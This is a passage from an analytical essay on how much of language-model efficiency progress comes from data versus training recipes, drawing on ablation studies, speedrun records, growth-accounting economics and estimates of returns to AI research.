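If the two gains were independent, the 2025 recipe and corpus together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured joint gain is about 15, so the two gains overlap by a factor of about 3. Any estimate of how much progress came from data has to assign this overlap to either the recipe or the corpus.

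One way is to change one thing at a time. If the corpus changes first, it contributes its full factor of 12.0, and the recipe then adds only 15/12.0, or 1.25. If the recipe changes first, it contributes 3.7 and the corpus adds 4.1. On a logarithmic scale, the shares are:

| Order of changes | Data's share | Recipe's share |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus first | ln 12.0 / ln 15 = 92% | 8% |
| Recipe first | ln 4.1 / ln 15 = 52% | 48% |
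| Average of the two orders | 72% | 28% |

The average is the Shapley value, the method that Ho and colleagues used to divide progress among four factors. For a joint gain J, data's average share is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\ln 12.0 - \ln 3.7}{2\ln J}$$

This share is much less sensitive to errors in J than either order on its own. The range for the yearly joint rate corresponds to a J of between 11 and 20, which puts the average share between 75 and 70 percent. At a J of 11, the 2025 recipe would add nothing once the new corpus was in place. Even if the gains had multiplied perfectly to 44, data's share would still be 66 percent. (The calculation assumes that each separate gain was measured with the other factor in its 2019 state. If both were measured with the other factor in its 2025 state, the 52 and 92 percent change places and the average stays the same.)

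The researchers report "3.24x more" compute efficiency gains from data than from models. That figure is the ratio of the two multipliers, 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models. Measured in doublings, data contributed 3.6 and models 1.9, so the gain from data was about 1.9 times as large.

### Are the two gains independent?

The researchers describe the gains from data and models as mostly independent. Their evidence is a grid of OLMES scores for all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They fitted an equation that adds a recipe effect and a corpus effect to an average score, and it explains 88 percent of the variation. The remaining 12 percent covers interactions and noise, which the grid cannot separate because they trained only one model for each combination.

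This is good evidence that a newer corpus tends to help old and new recipes alike, but it does not show that the compute savings multiply, because an additive equation can explain most of the variation in scores even when the savings overlap heavily. For example, if scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the gains might be 1 with the old corpus and recipe, 3.7 and 12.0 with only one of them replaced, and 15 with both replaced. An additive equation explains 94 percent of the variation among those four scores, but the joint gain is only a third of the product of the two separate gains.

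The overlap might arise because the two changes provide some of the same benefit. For example, a more efficient optimizer might help less when the text is already easy to learn from. The overlap might also come from the scale of the comparison. The new corpus alone matches the 2019 score with about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP instead of 10¹⁹, so the further benefit of the new recipe is measured on a much smaller model. If recipe improvements help small models less, the joint gain will be smaller than the product of the separate gains, even when corpus and recipe do not interact at any given scale.

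### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap within the recipe itself. They took a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with all the modern components they wanted to test and replaced one component at a time with an older version (ablation). They then compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They trained every model on C4, a filtered selection of web text.

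| Modern component and the one it replaced | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD as the optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

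They also built a "retro" transformer that combined the older normalization, word-order encoding, activation function and schedule. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern and retro models differ by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33.

They explain this by comparing a model to a car. A modern car with a Model T engine may run worse than a Model T did, because its other parts were not made for that engine. Similarly, an old component may do worse in a modern transformer than it did among the components of its own time. If so, removing one component at a time overstates what each contributed.

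At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM, and the retro transformer 4.69 times. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from the literature that innovations they did not test contribute less than a factor of 10. Together, all the changes therefore multiply efficiency by less than 100 at small scale, far below the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues extrapolated.

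### Why the transformer's gain grows with compute

To see whether scale accounts for the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at a range of sizes. The transformers had up to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to about 20 million. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted power laws to what remained:

$$L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}, \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

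The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. If the transformer uses compute C and the LSTM needs G times as much for the same loss, then setting the two losses equal gives

$$G = \left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.067} C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx 9.4\times10^{-6}\,C^{0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies G by about 2.4. With the rounded constants printed above, the formula gives:

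| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute the LSTM needs, relative to the transformer |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 220 |
| 10²¹ | 1,300 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,600 |

Most other changes had little effect on how quickly models improved with scale. The retro transformer's exponent is 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, and transformers trained with SGD improved with scale at about the same rate as those trained with AdamW.

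In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues put total progress from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360 times, measured at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They reach it by multiplying three factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's law | 352 | 72% |
| Switch from Kaplan's law to the Chinchilla law | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |

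The first two rows need to be read together. The LSTM in the comparison already has a compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens, and a transformer with an optimal split is ahead of it by about 1,300 times. Gundlach and colleagues divide this figure between the transformer and allocation by imagining a transformer held back by Kaplan's law and attributing a factor of 3.7 to correcting the law. The excess factors in the previous section suggest that real developers were usually closer to the optimum than that. If 1.6, the corrected excess factor for GPT-3, replaced 3.7, allocation's share would fall to about 6 percent and the transformer's would rise correspondingly.

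Earlier versions of the study gave other totals, including 6,930 for 2012 to 2023 and 21,400 for 2017 to 2025, so anyone quoting its figures needs to give the version and the period covered.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute budget at which Gundlach and colleagues report the total. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls this "heroically extrapolating" and notes that the scale dependence might change with scale. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and Ho understands that a shortage of compute kept them small.

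Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent to test how much depends on it. If the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays at its measured value, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the coefficients in front of the power laws stay fixed instead, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is more meaningful because most of the curves behind the second no longer pass through the measured losses. In every case, the move to the transformer and the correction of Kaplan's law remain the largest sources of progress.

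The power laws fit the measured points closely, so the more serious risk is that the LSTM was poorly tuned, which would make the comparison unfair. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. Earlier LSTM work recommended dropout, but Gundlach and colleagues lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 by turning it off. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might find even better settings. If those settings helped larger models more, the gap between the exponents would narrow and the total would fall sharply.

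Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They judge from Li and colleagues' comparisons that most common web corpora are within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency, and they leave data out of their total of 3,360. That total is smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Fogelson, one of the co-authors, has written that they do not claim the missing factor is the contribution of data. Gundlach and colleagues also list better tokenizers and a long tail of untested changes as possible causes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by Steven Byrnes, adds the techniques that made long context windows practical. The 22,000 is an extrapolation, so the gap may not need an explanation.

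### The choice of reference model

When a gain depends on scale, the choice of which old method to compare against affects the measured rate of progress as well as the total. For example, the mixture-of-experts models in the previous section keep improving relative to an LSTM but not relative to an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who used the LSTM as the baseline could correctly predict years of rapid growth even if no new method appeared.

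Gundlach and colleagues therefore distinguish a compute-equivalent gain function, which gives the gain at every level of compute, from a single multiplier calculated at one fixed level. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the difference using figures from the earlier version. Along the path of growing budgets from 2017 to 2025, the gain is 21,400, or a doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same methods give a gain of only 155, or a doubling about every 13 months. Most of that 155 comes from the switch from LSTM to transformer.

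Forethought, a research group, also argues that Gundlach and colleagues may understate scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues take the gain from mixture-of-experts models to be at most a factor of 2 at any scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, although their estimates differ widely, with one reporting a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. For data filtering, Forethought cites work that found the opposite pattern, in which the benefit shrinks as compute grows until it is best not to filter at all.

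### Speedruns on a fixed corpus

A public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, provides another measure of the model gain. Since 2024, contributors have competed to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The main track allows about 124 million active parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Every record comes with code and training curves. The rules hold the training data constant, so better data cannot explain any of the improvement.

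A 2026 analysis of the records, by a researcher who also worked on the study by Gundlach and colleagues, puts the total gain at roughly 30 times. Nearly all of it came from using fewer operations, and running them faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Architecture changes seem to have mattered most. These findings rely on AI models to estimate the operations and categorize the records, with spot checks of the categories.

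The analyst treats the starting point as a GPT-2-style recipe from 2019 and spreads the total gain over seven years, which gives a gain of 1.61 times a year. But contributors made most of the improvements after the competition began in 2024, so the yearly rate depends heavily on the starting date.

The speedrun rate is close to the 1.58 times a year that the analyst derives from the work of Gundlach and colleagues at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. The 1.58 figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the move to transformers, which the speedrun competition does not. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77 times.

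The speedrun may overstate the model gain for ordinary development. Contributors optimise for one loss, one model size and one set of hardware, and the competition's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. The gains are slightly smaller in a second track, which uses models of about 350 million parameters.

Comparisons with the original GPT-2 include the effect of better data but don't isolate it. By one uncertain estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, repeating the same text around ten times. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and the smallest with fewer than 10 billion. These results suggest gains of 3 to 4 times for the largest model and about 10 times for the smallest, but they combine the effects of cleaner text, less repetition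 and a number of tokens better suited to each model. FineWeb-Edu may also happen to suit HellaSwag. The speedrun analyst guesses that data quality alone, with the amount of data held constant, accounted for a factor of 2 to 4.

Karpathy's later project nanochat has the same limitation, because the recipe, the corpus and the hardware all changed together. It matches GPT-2 on the CORE tests for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster software and 8 from better data. Data would then account for 56 percent of the combined gain from data and learning algorithms, measured on a log scale. Byrnes offers these numbers only as a rough check that his wider account is plausible, and the comparison cannot confirm them.

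### Why the two experiments disagree about data

Adding a data gain of 3 to the total of Gundlach and colleagues would give data about 12 percent of the progress. The grid of recipes and corpora gives it 72 percent. The largest reason for the difference is the period. Gundlach and colleagues start with the LSTM, while the grid starts with GPT-2, which is already a transformer. The grid also gives every model a compute-optimal split, so it has no allocation gain to count. Data's share rises quickly when these two items come out of the longer comparison:

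| What the comparison includes | Gain apart from data | Data gain | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything since the LSTM | 3,360 | 3 | 12% |
| The same, without the move to transformers | 9.6 | 3 | 33% |
| The same, without allocation either | 2.6 | 3 | 53% |
| As the row above, with a larger data gain | 2.6 | 10 | 71% |

The last row depends on which corpora are compared. The factor of 3 is the spread among most common web corpora. Gundlach and colleagues note that Li and colleagues claim a gain of about 10 for their best corpus, and the grid likewise compares one of the best corpora of 2025 with a simple one from 2019. With a data gain of 10, the two studies give almost the same share. The match is partly luck, since the 2.6 and the 10 come from different scales and measures of performance. But in both studies, the published changes to the recipe after the transformer were equivalent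 to only a few times more compute.

The estimated gains also depend on how performance is measured. Gundlach and colleagues use loss on C4, while the grid uses multiple-choice tests. A corpus can raise scores on these tests by covering the right subjects, as Ultra-FineWeb does on science questions, so the data gain of 12 would probably be smaller on a broader measure. Recipes can also rank differently on the two measures. NeoX beat GPT-2 on loss but lost to it on OLMES.

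Scale is the hardest difference to resolve. A stricter filter tends to help less as compute budgets grow, while some gains from the recipe grow or appear only in big models. Both tendencies suggest that data's share at the largest budgets is below the grid's 72 percent, unless new sources and synthetic text offset them. Neither experiment varies the corpus above 10¹⁹ FLOP, so we don't know how much lower the share is.

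## Which gains come from new ideas and which from data work

Data gains can come from new ideas, such as a classifier that picks out good web pages, or from purchases, such as a thousand worked solutions written by paid mathematicians. Knowing data's exact share of software progress would therefore not be enough to work out how much of the progress came from new ideas. Economists had a similar problem in the 1950s, when they tried to explain why output had grown so much faster than labour and capital.

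### The unexplained part of economic growth

*Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) compared the American economy of 1869–78 with that of 1944–53. Output per person roughly quadrupled between the two periods. Capital per person tripled, but hours of work per person fell slightly, and labour made up about three-quarters of the combined index of inputs, so the index rose by only 14 percent per person. Output per unit of input therefore rose about 3.5-fold. Abramovitz called this increase "some sort of measure of our ignorance" because economists knew little about its causes.

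Robert Solow gave the calculation its standard form in 1957:

$$g_A = g_{\text{output}} - s_K\,g_{\text{capital}} - s_L\,g_{\text{labour}}$$

Each g is a growth rate, and s_K and s_L are capital's and labour's shares of national income. The remainder, g_A, is the Solow residual. Solow called it technical change, but he used the phrase for any growth his inputs did not explain, including growth from better-educated workers.

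The yearly rate of software progress is a residual. Ho and colleagues count as progress any improvement beyond what more compute would have brought, so their estimate includes gains from better training text, just as Solow's residual for economic growth included gains from better schooling.

Abramovitz suspected that part of his residual came from growth itself, since a larger economy can divide its labour more finely. Similarly, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute even if nobody improves the transformer.

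### Better inputs and better proportions

Abramovitz also thought that the usual statistics understated input growth and therefore overstated productivity. They counted every hour of work equally, whoever did it, and excluded education, training and research from investment, although all three raise later output.

In *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, Jorgenson and Griliches (1967) corrected the measures of labour and capital. Among other changes, they counted an hour from a better-educated worker as more labour, using pay to measure how much more. They concluded that growth in labour and capital accounted for almost all of America's postwar economic growth. The economist Denison disagreed. Later research found that improvements in labour and capital explained much of the residual, but not all of it.

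Counting tokens, like counting hours of work, ignores differences in quality. D gives a token from a textbook the same weight as one from a cookie notice, and replacing D with qD adjusts for quality. Economists can use wages as evidence of how productive different workers are, but most web text has no price. Researchers therefore have to infer q from the scores of the models they train, and the result depends on the tests they choose.

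Also in 1957, Michael Farrell distinguished two ways a firm can waste money. It can get less output from its inputs than the best firms do, which is technical inefficiency. It can also combine its inputs in needlessly expensive proportions, which economists now call allocative inefficiency. A firm's overall efficiency is the product of its technical and allocative efficiency.

A language model's inputs are its parameter count N and its number of training tokens D, and training takes 6ND FLOP. GPT-3 used 1.6 times the compute that the best split between N and D would have needed to reach the same loss, so its allocative efficiency was 1/1.6, or a little over 60 percent. The Chinchilla split would have raised this to 100 percent with the same training recipe and corpus.

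| In economics | In language models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical change | A new method | Replacing the LSTM with the transformer |
| Technical efficiency | Catching up with the best existing methods | Adopting a rival's published recipe |
| Input quality | A better corpus | Replacing OpenWebText with Ultra-FineWeb |
| Allocative efficiency | A better division of compute | Replacing Kaplan's split with Chinchilla's |

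### Dividing the residual among developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divided the residual according to who benefits from it. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If y is the fraction of questions a model answers correctly, their equation is

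$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The term δ_t is the same for every model released in period t, ν_j is the same for every model from developer j, and ε_i is what remains for the individual model. The estimated shared improvement between the earliest third of the study period and the latest is 0.69. Ten times the compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79, so this improvement has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5.

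Differences between developers are often larger. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft gets 60.5 times as much. Even within a single company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th.

Better data can raise any of the three terms. A public corpus that everyone adopts raises δ_t, a private one raises ν_j, and text prepared for a single model raises ε_i. Mertens and colleagues list datasets and teacher models as part of a developer's technology. Microsoft's Phi models are small and were trained largely on synthetic text, so much of the company's high factor may come from data and from the unrecorded compute of teacher models. The 41-fold gap between models widens to 186-fold on a set of difficult mathematics problems, and Mertens and colleagues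 suspect that some developers targeted mathematics.

It is hard to tell from outside a lab whether a gain came from new ideas or from data work. In a reply to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of their compute. The reader took this as a sign of gains that do not depend on distillation or synthetic text. Steven Byrnes answered that Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much book text as the corpus used for the other two, but he accepted that unpublished methods could also explain the result.

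### Millidge's case for data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters should treat data as a third source of progress alongside compute and algorithms. He thinks data accounts for much of the progress they usually call algorithmic. In his view, the only recent changes in method that have had a massive effect are mid-training, a stage of training on selected text after the main run, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. Both methods depend heavily on their datasets.

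His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. He writes that its architecture and training set-up are practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a training set that is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over generations. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling material that people don't test, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

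Millidge describes the evidence as "theoretically just vibes". The Qwen3 comparison does not isolate text quality, because training a model of a given size on more data also takes more compute. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls Millidge's argument the best he knows for the importance of data, but he is not fully convinced, because some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very rapid progress.

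Millidge proposed settling the question by training models with old and new recipes on old and new corpora, using the same compute, and said he would bet that the datasets mattered more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author named Han, reports the grid experiment from the previous section, which is close to Millidge's proposal and supports his view at small scale.

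One reply to Millidge's essay accepted the claim and added, "Still counts though." Data gains do count, because they save as much compute as model gains of the same size. But a forecaster also needs to know whether the next gain will require another idea, more money or more text.

### Four tests

Four questions help to answer this:

- **Reuse:** Can developers apply the result to their next model at no further cost?
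- **Recurring cost:** Do they have to pay again for each new skill or each new model?
- **Source:** Did researchers produce the gain, or did the developer buy it as labour, text or compute?
- **Repetition:** Can more work of the same kind produce another gain of similar size?

Data can be reusable and still be a recurring cost. A developer who has paid for 10,000 chemistry solutions can train every later model on them without buying them again, but still has to pay for new ones in law.

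| Gain | Reuse | Recurring cost | Source | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained quality filter | Yes | Small | Researchers | Limited by the supply of good text |
| Deduplication | Yes | Small, for each new crawl | Researchers | Very limited |
| Expert-written examples | Yes, for the same skill | For each new skill | Mostly bought | Yes, at a price |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Yes, until models master the task | For each new skill | Researchers and purchases | Yes, at a price |
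| Synthetic data | Yes | Compute for each new body of text | Researchers and compute | Yes, while teacher models improve |
| Chinchilla split | Yes | None | Researchers | No |

### Filtering a finite stock

A quality filter is like a new optimizer in that researchers find it by experiment and anyone can use it once it is published. One reader told Byrnes that he had always assumed compute savings from such filters were part of algorithmic progress. He noted that a filtering algorithm, rather than a person, chose the pages in FineWeb-Edu.

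A filter can only find good text that already exists. Patel and Han describe this kind of curation as "consumption of a finite stock". A developer who has already taken the best tenth of the web cannot get the same gain from those pages again. Patel and Han add that some leading models train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text for their size, which makes a strict filter harder to use. A better filter is therefore a reusable idea, but the supply of good text limits its gains unless new text is added.

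Much of the research behind filters is routine trial and error. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said automated researchers could simply test many such improvements. Expert-written data is different, because running more experiments does not provide knowledge that nobody has written down.

Deduplication is an even clearer case of an idea that developers can reuse but gain little from repeating. Once they have deleted the duplicates they can find in a dataset, they can remove more only if better matching catches copies that earlier programs missed.

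### Paying for each new skill

AI companies also pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions, answers and step-by-step reasoning. Millidge puts the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at around $1 billion each and believes that most of it comes from large AI developers. Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, puts Surge AI's revenue at over $1 billion and says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs.

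These figures are second-hand, and a supplier's revenue does not show how much its data improved any model. Millidge thinks data spending is well below compute spending but may be growing at a similar rate, by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, though he says he lacks the data to claim this. The figures do show that part of the residual comes from purchased data that the estimates do not measure. In Jorgenson and Griliches's terms, expert data is an input, so an estimate that subtracts only compute will count the data's effects as productivity.

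Some of the money pays for reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model practises tasks. Millidge describes near-exact copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, and simulated browsers, terminals and file systems. Developers combine these environments with many recordings of people doing common tasks.

He compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote specialists' rules into software by hand. He thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and very slow. In a longer reply to his essay, a commenter makes the opposite case. Companies could keep finding valuable skills that models lack, building training material for them and adding it to the next model, until most jobs are automated within about a decade. The cost per skill might also fall, because AI is beginning to automate the work of building environments and because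 models pick up some abilities without specific training. For example, Anthropic's model Claude got better at the game Pokémon, and the commenter says it hadn't been trained on it.

The commenter is unsure which of the two views is right and asks how much it would cost to train models for every major job as intensively as developers now train them for mathematics and code. This is hard for outsiders to answer because companies disclose little about their training data.

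Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The essay concludes that data shortages would slow progress but not prevent it from accelerating. It adds that each new method, like each new skill, requires new data, because human writing contains many examples of how to use existing techniques but none for a technique that an AI system has just invented. Forethought expects AI systems to generate the missing examples, though this would take some time.

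Training environments are hard to classify as ideas or data work because they depend on a training method. A reply to Byrnes's essay points out that tasks for RLVR would be useless if nobody had invented RLVR. Conversely, Millidge argues that reinforcement learning started to work partly because better data had produced models that sometimes succeeded at a task, since a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

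A Shapley value does not measure how much effort went into each contribution. Suppose the tasks and the method each give no gain alone but together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10. Whichever is added second gets credit for the whole factor, so averaging over both orders gives each half the credit. The split would be the same if the method had taken ten years of research and the tasks a weekend.

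### Text that models write

Byrnes classifies synthetic data as a data-related improvement. The same reader who raised the RLVR objection calls it algorithmic, because better algorithms produce better synthetic data. He gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, so its success can't be credited to buying better data.

The two also disagree about distillation. The reader argues that it gives a one-time gain, because once every company distils its large models into small ones, the small models improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes replies that this is enough to keep efficiency rising. For example, a 40-billion-parameter student of a newer, better teacher might match a 100-billion-parameter student of an older one. The reader accepts this for students of a fixed size, with a possible exception for training on synthetic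 reasoning.

Synthetic data is a reusable idea that researchers had to invent only once, but its continuing gains come from better teacher models. Teacher models improve through new methods, human data and more compute, so a student model's gains can come from all three. Better ways of generating and checking text could also produce new gains without a better teacher. Patel and Han name the effectiveness of synthetic data as a priority for future research.

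### A discovery about proportions

The Chinchilla split was clearly a research result, but its saving is allocative because developers used the same kinds of parameters and tokens in different proportions. Farrell's categories classify a change by how it saves compute, regardless of how it was discovered.

Byrnes treats Chinchilla as the correction of a single mistake. He argues that developers always try to tune their settings and that, apart from this mistake, they kept them close to the best values. He suggests that nobody corrected it until 2022 because it mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs.

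Once compute is split optimally between model size and training data, the gain from improving the split cannot be repeated. Later changes, such as better text, can shift the optimal split, but adjusting to these shifts yields far less.

### Research that the yearly rate misses

Byrnes divides progress into five groups: the core learning algorithm, techniques for long context windows, optimizations for particular hardware, better data, and changes that he thinks do not reduce to efficiency, such as RLVR. He guesses that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. He raised this from a factor of 3 to 5 after readers pointed out techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. He describes himself as far from an expert on the subject.

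One reader disputes the last of Byrnes's five groups, arguing that if a small model with RLVR matches a larger one without it, the gain can be measured as compute. Davidson and colleagues' definition supports this view wherever more compute would eventually let the old method catch up. For tasks that the old method could not learn at any scale, the gain has no finite value, so Byrnes's separate category makes sense.

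Hardware optimization takes a lot of research but adds little to the yearly rate. Another reader, in a comment drafted largely with Claude, collected figures from large training runs. Developers achieved 30 percent of their chips' peak speed with Megatron-LM in 2019, 46 percent with PaLM in 2022 and about 39 percent with Llama 4 in 2025. Keeping this share steady is hard because larger clusters lose more time moving data between chips.

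Byrnes gives the example of a company that runs its chips at 60 percent of peak speed, buys more chips and drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then get back to 60 percent, making the new chips 1.5 times as productive. An outside observer sees more compute but the same efficiency as before. Byrnes suspects that some insiders also count this work as algorithmic progress. That might help explain why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, though Byrnes says he is still confused about the figure.

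The same reasoning applies when Patel and Han credit model research with making larger amounts of compute usable. Their examples include FlashAttention, which runs the transformer's attention step faster and with less memory, and mixture-of-experts models, which also save compute directly. Valuing this research requires knowing how large a model developers could have trained without it, and neither Byrnes nor Patel and Han give a figure.

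## How the split changes the estimated returns to research

An estimate of r divides growth in efficiency by growth in research effort. Most published rates of software progress in language models include data gains, but the figure for effort may leave out the people who produced those gains. A filter written by a company's own researchers and a set of solutions bought from chemists can save the same amount of compute but affect r differently.

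### The law behind the ratio

The usual starting point is a law for the production of ideas that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. With A for compute efficiency and E for research effort, it is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much growth rises when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in the scaling law, sets how fast ideas become harder to find. If this β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth from the same effort.

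Suppose that A and E grow at constant rates, g_A and g_E. The left-hand side is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too, and E^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. That means λg_E = βg_A, or

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

This matches the earlier definition of r. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so each doubling of cumulative effort comes with r doublings of efficiency.

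The threshold of 1 also follows from the law. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up as A rises if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1.

The ratio of growth rates is a good estimate of r only if growth has been steady. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested the ratio on the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew 23 percent a year, so the ratio gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole law to the detailed record gives an r of 0.83, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. λg_E is then 0.09 and βg_A is 0.26, so growth should have been slowing down, and the ratio overstates r almost threefold.

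### What the published estimates count

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four other kinds of software. They had only an average rate of progress for these, so they combined it with broad starting assumptions about λ and β.

| Software | Progress | Effort | r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Efficiency doubles every 9 months, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers on the subject | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
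| Reinforcement learning | Sample efficiency doubles every 11 months, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers on the subject | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers, which test logical formulas | Efficiency doubles every 2 years, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers on the subject | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | Efficiency doubles every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers on the subject | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |
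| Stockfish | Playing strength converted to compute, 2013–2024 | Tests run per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |

None of these estimates is for language models, and SAT solvers and linear programming have no training text to improve. The figures depend heavily on how effort is measured. Erdil and colleagues warn that a count of researchers can miss growth in the compute used for experiments. In a young field, a narrow count tends to grow much faster than a broad one, which lowers the estimate of r.

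Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the returns to research for language models. They count three inputs as effort: human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that help with research. They calculate the growth of effort as the average of the three inputs' growth rates, weighted by how much companies spend on each input. They assume that companies minimise their costs, which implies that an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by 1 percent.

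Staff at the leading companies has grown 2 to 3 times a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3 times. For the third input, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That implies much faster growth in effort now, but companies do not publish how much of their research spending goes on this input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that its share is still low and that effort grows 3 times a year. For efficiency, they use the rate of 3 times a year from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. This gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1, exactly at the threshold. With the same growth in effort, an efficiency rate of 2.5 times a year would give 0.83, and Anson Ho's best guess of 10 times a year would give 2.1. In a 2026 research note on METR's website, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and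 describe it as a first draft.

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also studied the returns to AI software research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they modelled effort as a combination of human researchers, AI capabilities and experiment compute, and found that progress would not accelerate if AI systems did not contribute to research. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho credits Eth and Davidson with noticing that the usual estimates of r assume that software improves threefold a year, which he considers too slow.

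Cunningham and colleagues treat data inconsistently. Their model makes data an input to AI capabilities separate from algorithmic efficiency, but the rate of 3 times a year includes gains from better data. Their measure of effort also leaves out what companies pay for data. If purchased data produced a large part of the measured progress, and spending on it grew faster than the inputs they count, their estimate of r is too high.

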